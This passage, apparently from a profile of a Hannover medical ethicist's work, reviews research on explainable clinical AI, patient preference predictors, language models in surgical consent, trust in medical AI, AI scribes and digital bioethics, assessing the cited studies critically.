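A doctor can offer the fourth level only if some method produces an explanation. Lindner began with nearest-neighbour models, which need no extra method. Such a model stores every training image with its label, "cancer" or "no cancer". To classify a new image, it finds the K stored images closest to it and takes a majority vote. If K is five and four of the neighbours show cancer, the answer is "cancer", and the doctor can look at all five. These models satisfy the second, third and fourth levels together, but they are less accurate than deep neural networks. Their explanations also depend on how the model measures closeness. If it compares brightness point by point, two X-rays may be neighbours because the same machine took them.

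Deep networks need separate methods. One is the counterfactual, which for images means greying out a region and running the network again. If the answer changes from "cancer" to "no cancer", that region mattered. Another is the saliency map, which colours the image according to how much each part contributed to the result. Saliency maps are probably the most common method in medicine, but they are often blurred. Even a sharp map shows only where the network found something, and the doctor still has to guess what it was.

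A table in the article rates five such methods against the three higher levels, and one entry appears to be a mistake. Feature visualisation generates artificial images that strongly activate a chosen part of the network, which shows, for example, that some units respond to edges and others to textures. The table rates this method as providing explainability, but Lindner writes in the text that it cannot explain why the network classified a specific image as cancer. The text is right, because the method does not use the patient's image. The table is based on the taxonomy by Graziani and colleagues, who did not credit feature visualisation with explainability either.

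Ropinski's part relies on an experiment with written explanations, which Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018) reported in *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*. They started with a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays about as well as a radiologist. They left it unchanged and trained a second network to turn its internal signals into a standard sentence describing the fracture's location and appearance. Five doctors then rated explanations for 30 fractures on a scale from 1 to 10, imagining that each diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source. Saliency maps averaged 4.4, sentences 7.0, and both together 8.8.

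Ropinski thought the ratings clearly showed that explanations should not be only visual. He also wrote that the generated sentences described the type and location of fractures better than the original radiology reports, but he was right only about the type. A radiologist who checked 200 cases found the character of the fracture properly described in 98% of the generated sentences and 78% of the original reports. The location was properly described in 90% of the generated sentences and 99% of the original reports.

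The ratings measure how satisfied the doctors were. All 30 images showed real fractures, so the ratings don't show whether the sentences would help a doctor notice a wrong diagnosis or would make it more convincing. A radiologist supplied the descriptive terms after the first network was finished, and the second network learned to describe fractures in those terms. Its description can be correct without giving the reason the first network detected a fracture. Gale and colleagues defended this approach by pointing out that doctors' own explanations often come after the fact too. The comparison is fair, but the fourth level concerns why the system gave its result, and a plausible sentence may not explain that.

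Doctors still have a low opinion of saliency maps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of AI for a muscle disease, radiologists complained that the highlighted areas were "very broad and generic" and sometimes in the wrong place. Five of the seven participants fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

### Does accuracy require opacity?

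The 2021 and 2023 articles both assume that the more accurate an AI system is, the harder it is to understand. This is true in Lindner's example, where a deep network classifies images better than a nearest-neighbour model, but it is doubtful as a general rule. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that deep learning is necessarily more accurate. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) quote the argument that many of the most powerful models score well because they fit the test data too closely. They also quote a report about a system for diabetic eye disease that beat specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand.

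The article's four levels show that explicability conflicts with accuracy less than its authors suggested. Telling patients that AI is involved, how it generally works and what a particular product was trained on doesn't reduce accuracy. At the fourth level, counterfactuals and saliency maps don't change the network, and neither did the sentence generator for hip fractures. Accuracy falls only if developers replace the network with a simpler model.

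The explanations these added methods give may be untrue. Graziani and colleagues warned that one result can support several interpretations, and that someone can extract fair-looking rules from an unfair model. A simpler model may therefore be worth some loss of accuracy, especially when its inputs are facts that doctors recognise. Doctors understood the flaw in the pneumonia model that Adams discussed as soon as an analysis revealed it, because "has asthma" means something to them, unlike a single point in an X-ray.

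### Must clinical AI be explainable?

Ethicists disagree on the answer. Of the 44 articles Freyer and colleagues found that took a position, 27 rejected a general requirement and 17 supported one. The best-known objection is that medicine already uses drugs that work for unknown reasons, so a stricter standard for AI would be a double standard. Defenders of the requirement replied that evidence for an AI system is more likely to mislead than evidence from a drug trial, and that doctors can at least say something useful about how they decided. Both sides have distrusted methods like saliency maps. Some concluded that doctors should rely on trials instead, and others that only models simple enough to follow are acceptable.

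Of the 44 articles, 14 let the standard depend on the context, as the four levels do, and the other 30 argued for one standard for all contexts.

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus and no trend over time. They thought there was a compelling case against black boxes that decide alone, but not against all black boxes that advise a doctor. They argued that patients already consent to treatment for conditions with unknown causes. A doctor who cannot see inside a system can still check whether its training data included people like the patient.

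That check belongs to the third level, and so does much of what other opponents of the requirement want. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, for example, ask for enough information about data, bias, performance and the system's role to contest a result. The main disagreement is therefore about the fourth level. Ursin and his co-authors used Ploug and Holm's demands to define interpretability but let doctors leave it out when the stakes are low, so their scale can require less than some critics of explainability do.

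*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (2025) proposes giving every patient some of this information. It suggests a one-sentence disclosure, then a 30-second summary of the system's purpose, its main limits and any groups for whom it works less well. Patients who want more can scan a code. The doctor then asks the patient to say in their own words what the AI adds. The whole conversation should take 60 to 90 seconds.

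Even this may take too long in an emergency, when the stakes rule requires the fullest explanation but there is the least time to give it. Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, suggested that urgency could justify more flexible standards and high stakes could justify stricter ones. The 33 papers they reviewed mostly treated the ethical issues superficially, with little discussion of how urgency and high stakes might change them.

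## Consent, trust and language models: the work in Hannover since 2022

The four levels of explicability depend on the patient being able to say how much he wants to hear. An unconscious patient in intensive care cannot do this, and if he has left no usable advance directive, his doctors and relatives must work out what he would have wanted. Relatives often guess wrong, and guessing is stressful for them. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would use data about the patient and about other people's wishes to estimate whether he would accept a treatment. Ursin co-wrote two papers about such tools, both with Lasse Benzinger of the Hannover institute as first author.

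### Predicting what a patient would want

In *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (2023), Benzinger, Ursin and three colleagues collected the reasons academic authors had given for and against using AI in ethical decisions about individual patients. They searched four databases in September 2022 and analysed 44 publications, only one of which was based on empirical research. Four of the five tools discussed were only proposals, so there was little to test. The fifth, METHAD, takes a patient's condition and wishes as numbers and returns a score between 0 (against an intervention) and 1 (in favour). Its developers had tried it only in hypothetical settings.

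Most of the reasons concern autonomy. Supporters expected a predictor to be more accurate than relatives, so more patients would get the treatment they want. Critics replied that it reduces a person to statistical correlations, and that preferences change too much for any model to predict them well. Authors also disagreed about the effect on relatives. A prediction might reassure them, or unsettle them if it contradicted their view. Rid and Wendler themselves warned that hospitals might adjust such a tool to suit their budgets. Benzinger and colleagues showed which reasons are common but did not grade them, because ethicists have no agreed standard for doing so.

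The team sorted the reasons under the four principles plus explicability, which they called an additional principle. They were surprised that justice came up so rarely and thought explicability had also received too little attention. Two years earlier, Ursin had argued that medicine does not need explicability as an additional principle. Using it as a heading for sorting arguments does no harm, but the conclusion again calls it an additional principle, so the group's wording does not reflect his earlier position.

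Benzinger, Epping and colleagues then surveyed doctors in Germany for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024), on which Ursin was the third of four authors. They recruited 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists from an online panel and paid each 10 euros. The doctors read a short description of a future program that would predict an incapacitated patient's preferences from the medical record. They then rated statements about it on a five-point scale and wrote down the opportunities and risks they saw.

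The doctors were sceptical but did not reject the idea. Dehumanisation was the risk they mentioned most (146 times), well ahead of overreliance (55) and wrong predictions (46). The main benefits they saw were speed (122) and objectivity (88). One doctor pointed out that many healthy people cannot imagine living with a disability, while people with disabilities often report a good quality of life and want every available treatment. A program trained on the wishes of healthy people would wrongly predict what people with disabilities want. Another doctor wrote that irrational decisions can be legitimate and that the program would ignore them. However, a program trained on real choices would learn the irrational ones too.

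More than 70% of the doctors fully agreed that they wanted to be able to trace how the program reached its result, and the authors named limited explicability as one of the factors driving the doctors' reluctance. Their data support this only weakly. Doctors who cared more about explicability were less willing to accept the program, but the correlation was −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in acceptance.

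Doctors viewed clinical ethics support services, whose staff discuss difficult cases with the people involved, more favorably. About 82% had access to one, and 92% of those without access wanted it. But four in ten of those with access had never used it, and the survey compared an existing service with a program doctors had to imagine. The sample was also 69% male, and doctors on an online panel may like technology more than their colleagues do.

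Whether a predictor respects autonomy depends on what autonomy means. If it means making one's own decisions, neither a program nor a relative can help an unconscious patient. If it means getting treatment that fits one's values, an accurate prediction helps, at least for patients whose wishes are typical of the people in the data. The second meaning is the relevant one once a patient can no longer decide, so the case for a predictor depends mainly on its accuracy and on who can overrule it. In an earlier survey by Wendler and colleagues, patients supported a predictor if it was more accurate and eased the burden on their relatives, but they wanted the relative's judgement to prevail if the two disagreed.

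### Simulated empathy before an operation

Surgeons often leave much of the consent conversation to junior colleagues, who may lack the time or knowledge to do it well. In *Consent-GPT* (2023), Allen, Earp and colleagues considered giving the task instead to conversational AI built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write fluent answers. Pranab Rudra, a research associate in Hannover, wrote about the same use in *Large language models for surgical informed consent* (2025), with Ursin as fourth of five authors. The paper discusses simulated empathy, or sentences that sound as if the program cared about a frightened patient.

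*Evaluating the Presence of Empathic Communication in ChatGPT-Produced Clinical Notes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT wrote measurably empathic notes when prompted to, and describes the result as linguistic imitation. This matters for consent because a patient who mistakes the imitation for real concern may trust the program's explanation for a bad reason. A tired junior doctor may also recite kind phrases, but the doctor can stop after noticing that the patient is confused or under pressure from a relative.

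Recent reviews give software a smaller role than replacing the junior doctor. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (2026) recommends using it to prepare patients, make forms easier to read and answer routine questions. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) adds that AI cannot establish a patient's capacity, voluntariness or final authorisation, which leaves disclosure and understanding among the five elements of consent. The evidence on language models in surgical consent still comes mainly from simulations and analyses of documents, so it shows little about how patients respond to simulated empathy on the day before an operation.

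The same five authors turned to medical research in *Algorithmic Nudging for Clinical Trial Participation* (2026). Nudging means steering people towards a choice without removing the alternatives, so voluntariness is the element of consent most at risk. Ursin was also first author of *Mind the trap* (2026), a short commentary on humanisation and the ethics of conversational AI.

### Trust and reliance

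Patients need to trust the person who informs them. In *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025) argued that patients cannot trust an AI system in the same sense. Ursin was the last of the paper's four authors. They drew on the distinction between relying on AI, which people can do, and trusting it, which they cannot. Hatherley (2020) had applied this distinction to medicine in *Limits of trust in medical AI*.

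On one view, trust requires someone who is both competent and willing, and who could therefore betray it. A driver trusts a friend to return her car because he owes it to her, but she only relies on the car to start, because it started yesterday. An AI system has no will, so on this view it can be reliable but not trustworthy. The phrase "trustworthy AI", which an expert group of the European Union uses, can then properly describe only how people and institutions use a system.

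Some philosophers define trust more broadly. Mariarosaria Taddeo's "e-trust", for example, depends on how often an agent has succeeded at similar tasks. Buhr and colleagues answered that a success rate explains only why a system is reliable. This part of the dispute is largely about the meaning of a word. Mainz, in *Medical AI*, a reply to Hatherley, asked whether trust is really the issue. Under either definition, somebody has to judge whether the system is reliable. If neither doctor nor patient can do so, there is what Buhr and colleagues call a "reliability gap". The patient then has to trust the doctor, who vouches for the system's reliability but cannot check it either.

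To find such gaps, they applied three criteria from computational reliabilism to three cases. This theory justifies using a computer's results by the reliability of the process that produced them.

| Case | Can the doctor verify the results? | Can the doctor judge how it copes with new data? | Can the doctor judge its record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma detection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast of Alzheimer's disease | Only partly, and years later | Yes | Yes |
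| Psychotherapy chatbot | No | No | Only whether its answers are plausible |

Buhr and colleagues assess melanoma detection too generously. They thought that doctors could discover bias by using the system on their own patients. But a dermatologist learns of a missed melanoma only if the patient comes back, and one practice sees too few cases to show that a system does worse on, say, dark skin. Doctors depend on published trials here too, so the gap still exists, though it is smaller than with a chatbot.

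The assessment of the chatbot has a different problem. The authors replaced the third criterion, the system's record, with plausibility, but a chatbot can give plausible answers for months without helping the patient. They also argued that success with one patient cannot predict success with another, because psychotherapy is individual. The same is true of human therapists, yet researchers test psychotherapy in trials. A trial could establish a record for the chatbot even if it remained just as opaque.

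Buhr and colleagues concluded that the more opaque and autonomous a system is, the more the patient's trust in the doctor has to compensate, which may overburden the doctor. Studies of prostate cancer patients support the claim that trust in the doctor has to compensate. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), 86% of patients trusted health care institutions and 69% had never used AI in diagnostics. Patients often looked to the doctor to explain and oversee the AI's results. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (2025), earlier good experiences with doctors were a precondition for trusting AI. One man cited the treatment of his hernia, knee and shoulder, which makes his trust understandable but isn't evidence that diagnostic software is reliable.

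The same four authors, Onder, Rudra and colleagues, have since extended the argument in a conference paper, *Trust Over Time*. They note that trust in medicine has usually grown over repeated contact, and argue that AI changes this pattern as well.

### Assistant, ally or agent

If doctors have to vouch for an AI system, it matters what they call it. Some radiologists feared that AI would replace them, and others replied that it would only augment their work. This debate led to a project that Hannover Medical School lists as "The false Dichotomy of Competition and Cooperation". The resulting article, *Metaphors in Digital Radiology* (2025), by Ursin, Katharina Fürholzer and Salloch, examines what such metaphors imply about responsibility.

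*Beyond the algorithm* (2026), a review of ethics in radiology and oncology, argues that words like "assistant" and "ally" suggest a moral agent where there is none, which may weaken the doctor's sense of accountability or lead people to blame the software. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (2025) also says that human terms for machines can confuse people, but asks whether using them might also do some good. Such metaphors don't change who is legally liable, but only an experiment could show whether they affect how carefully a doctor checks a result.

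According to Hannover Medical School's *Announcements*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published an interview with Salloch under the headline "AI cannot take responsibility". Yet she and Ursin chose the word "agent" for AI scribes, software that records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and drafts a note for the medical record. In polls by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, the share of GPs using AI scribes rose from 22% in 2024 to 40% in 2025.

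In *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, Ursin and Salloch (2026) called AI scribes "epistemic agents" because a scribe selects, arranges and phrases what later doctors will treat as knowledge. They added that a scribe is not a full agent, because it lacks intentions, and that the physician remains responsible for the note. With these qualifications the term is defensible, but it invites the same misunderstanding as "assistant". The argument also holds without the term, because an omission in the record can harm a patient whether or not its source is an agent.

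Scribes are attractive because documentation wears doctors out. In one study that Ursin and Salloch cite, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Another study, which had a control group, found that users spent less time in the records system but found no difference in after-hours documentation or the number of completed visits.

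Ursin and Salloch's main worry was that doctors who only edit a finished draft may no longer notice what is missing, because writing a note is part of working out what is wrong with the patient. They accepted that less typing can leave more attention for diagnosis and listening, but saw a danger in doctors no longer doing the summarising and weighing themselves. They therefore recommended that a scribe ask the doctor to confirm or refine the key conclusions instead of filling them in by itself. This takes time, and they also wanted doctors to be able to correct notes without more work overall. They recognised that doctors might tire of the prompts, and also suggested periodic audits.

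The first question for patients is whether they know that a scribe is listening, which is the lowest of the four levels. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with strong accents and speech impairments, so the record may omit or distort what these patients said. Ursin and Salloch described this as testimonial injustice, a philosophical term for unfairly discounting what someone says. A scribe may also record a standard examination that never took place. Some critics regret that scribes drop small talk. Ursin and Salloch pointed out that doctors rarely wrote it down either, and were more concerned that people might stop making it once they know a machine is sorting what is useful from what isn't.

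A word-for-word transcript would help patients contest errors and remember what doctors tell them, since they immediately forget up to 80% of it. But *Beyond human ears* (2025) warns that stored transcripts may be stolen, that lawyers may demand them, and that companies may use them to train new products, which patients may not expect. Ursin and Salloch proposed keeping transcripts only with the patient's consent and only for a limited "contestability window", after which the system deletes them by default. They did not say how long the window should be. They also wanted stricter safeguards where patients are more vulnerable, such as stronger consent routines in psychiatry and delayed use of the scribe when a doctor breaks bad news.

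### Digital bioethics

Ursin and Salloch have also written about how ethicists should use computers. In *The birth of the "digital turn" in bioethics?* (2022), they applied the term "digital bioethics" to any use of advanced data technology to answer research questions in bioethics. Schneider, Vayena and Blasimme had already called for such a turn in *Digital bioethics* (2021). They wanted researchers to collect online discussions and trace how ethical issues take shape in them.

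Several organisations funded work on the subject. In February 2023 the European Association of Centres of Medical Ethics gave Ursin, Timmermann and Tomasz Żuradzki of Kraków €1,000 to plan a joint project. They intended to survey which digital tools bioethicists use and to base training on the results. In October 2023 the German Research Foundation (DFG) began funding a three-year network of 14 experts, with Salloch as spokesperson and Ursin as a member. Ursin also led a symposium on digital bioethics with support from the Volkswagen Foundation.

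In *Digital bioethics*, Starke, Balke and colleagues (2026) defined the field by its methods. Ursin was tenth of the twelve authors, and Salloch was last. Under their definition, a computer analysis of social media posts about gene editing belongs to the field, even though gene editing is not a digital topic. A philosophical argument about whether AI must be explainable falls outside it, in what they called "bioethics of the digital". Most of Ursin's publications on AI belong to this second group. His computer searches of Greek medical texts are closer to digital bioethics in method, although they were history and not ethics. His institute's website still uses "digital bioethics" for both kinds of bioethics.

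Michiel De Proost and Veerle Provoost objected in 2024 to announcing another "turn" and argued for continuity with existing empirical methods. Starke and colleagues accepted that there is continuity but replied that some digital methods change how ethicists gain knowledge, because they simulate moral reasoning or handle more text than anyone could read. The reply is stronger for simulation than for the amount of text, since survey researchers have long drawn conclusions from more answers than one person could study closely. Starke and colleagues also mentioned that a defined field attracts funding more easily, which is a good practical reason for a label but does not show that the field is distinct.

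They acknowledged that social media platforms reward outrage and self-promotion, so a researcher who counts posts may mistake the effects of a platform's design for public opinion. They also acknowledged that data cannot answer a moral question without a moral argument. Salloch had earlier criticised some digital projects for lacking one.

### Habilitation and committee work

Ursin's habilitation thesis of October 2025 is titled *Ethical challenges of diagnostics with artificial intelligence*, with informed consent and explicability in its subtitle. His habilitation covers the ethics, history and theory of medicine. According to Hannover Medical School, he has also sat on its ethics committee's subcommittee for clinical drug trials since 2025. Since 2022 he has helped coordinate a working group on health and digitalisation in the Academy for Ethics in Medicine, a professional association.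 As of late November 2026, his institute had announced no new post for him.

Ursin's publications on AI deal with medicine and research methods. The list he compiled in July 2026 has no title on catastrophic risk or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In a 2025 article, he and Eike Petersen argue for assessing disease on a continuous scale instead of sorting patients into categories.

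The list also includes *Sustainability as a principle of biomedical ethics*, a paper by Timmermann and Ursin that was still in review in July 2026. Five years earlier, the two had argued against adding explicability to the four principles.
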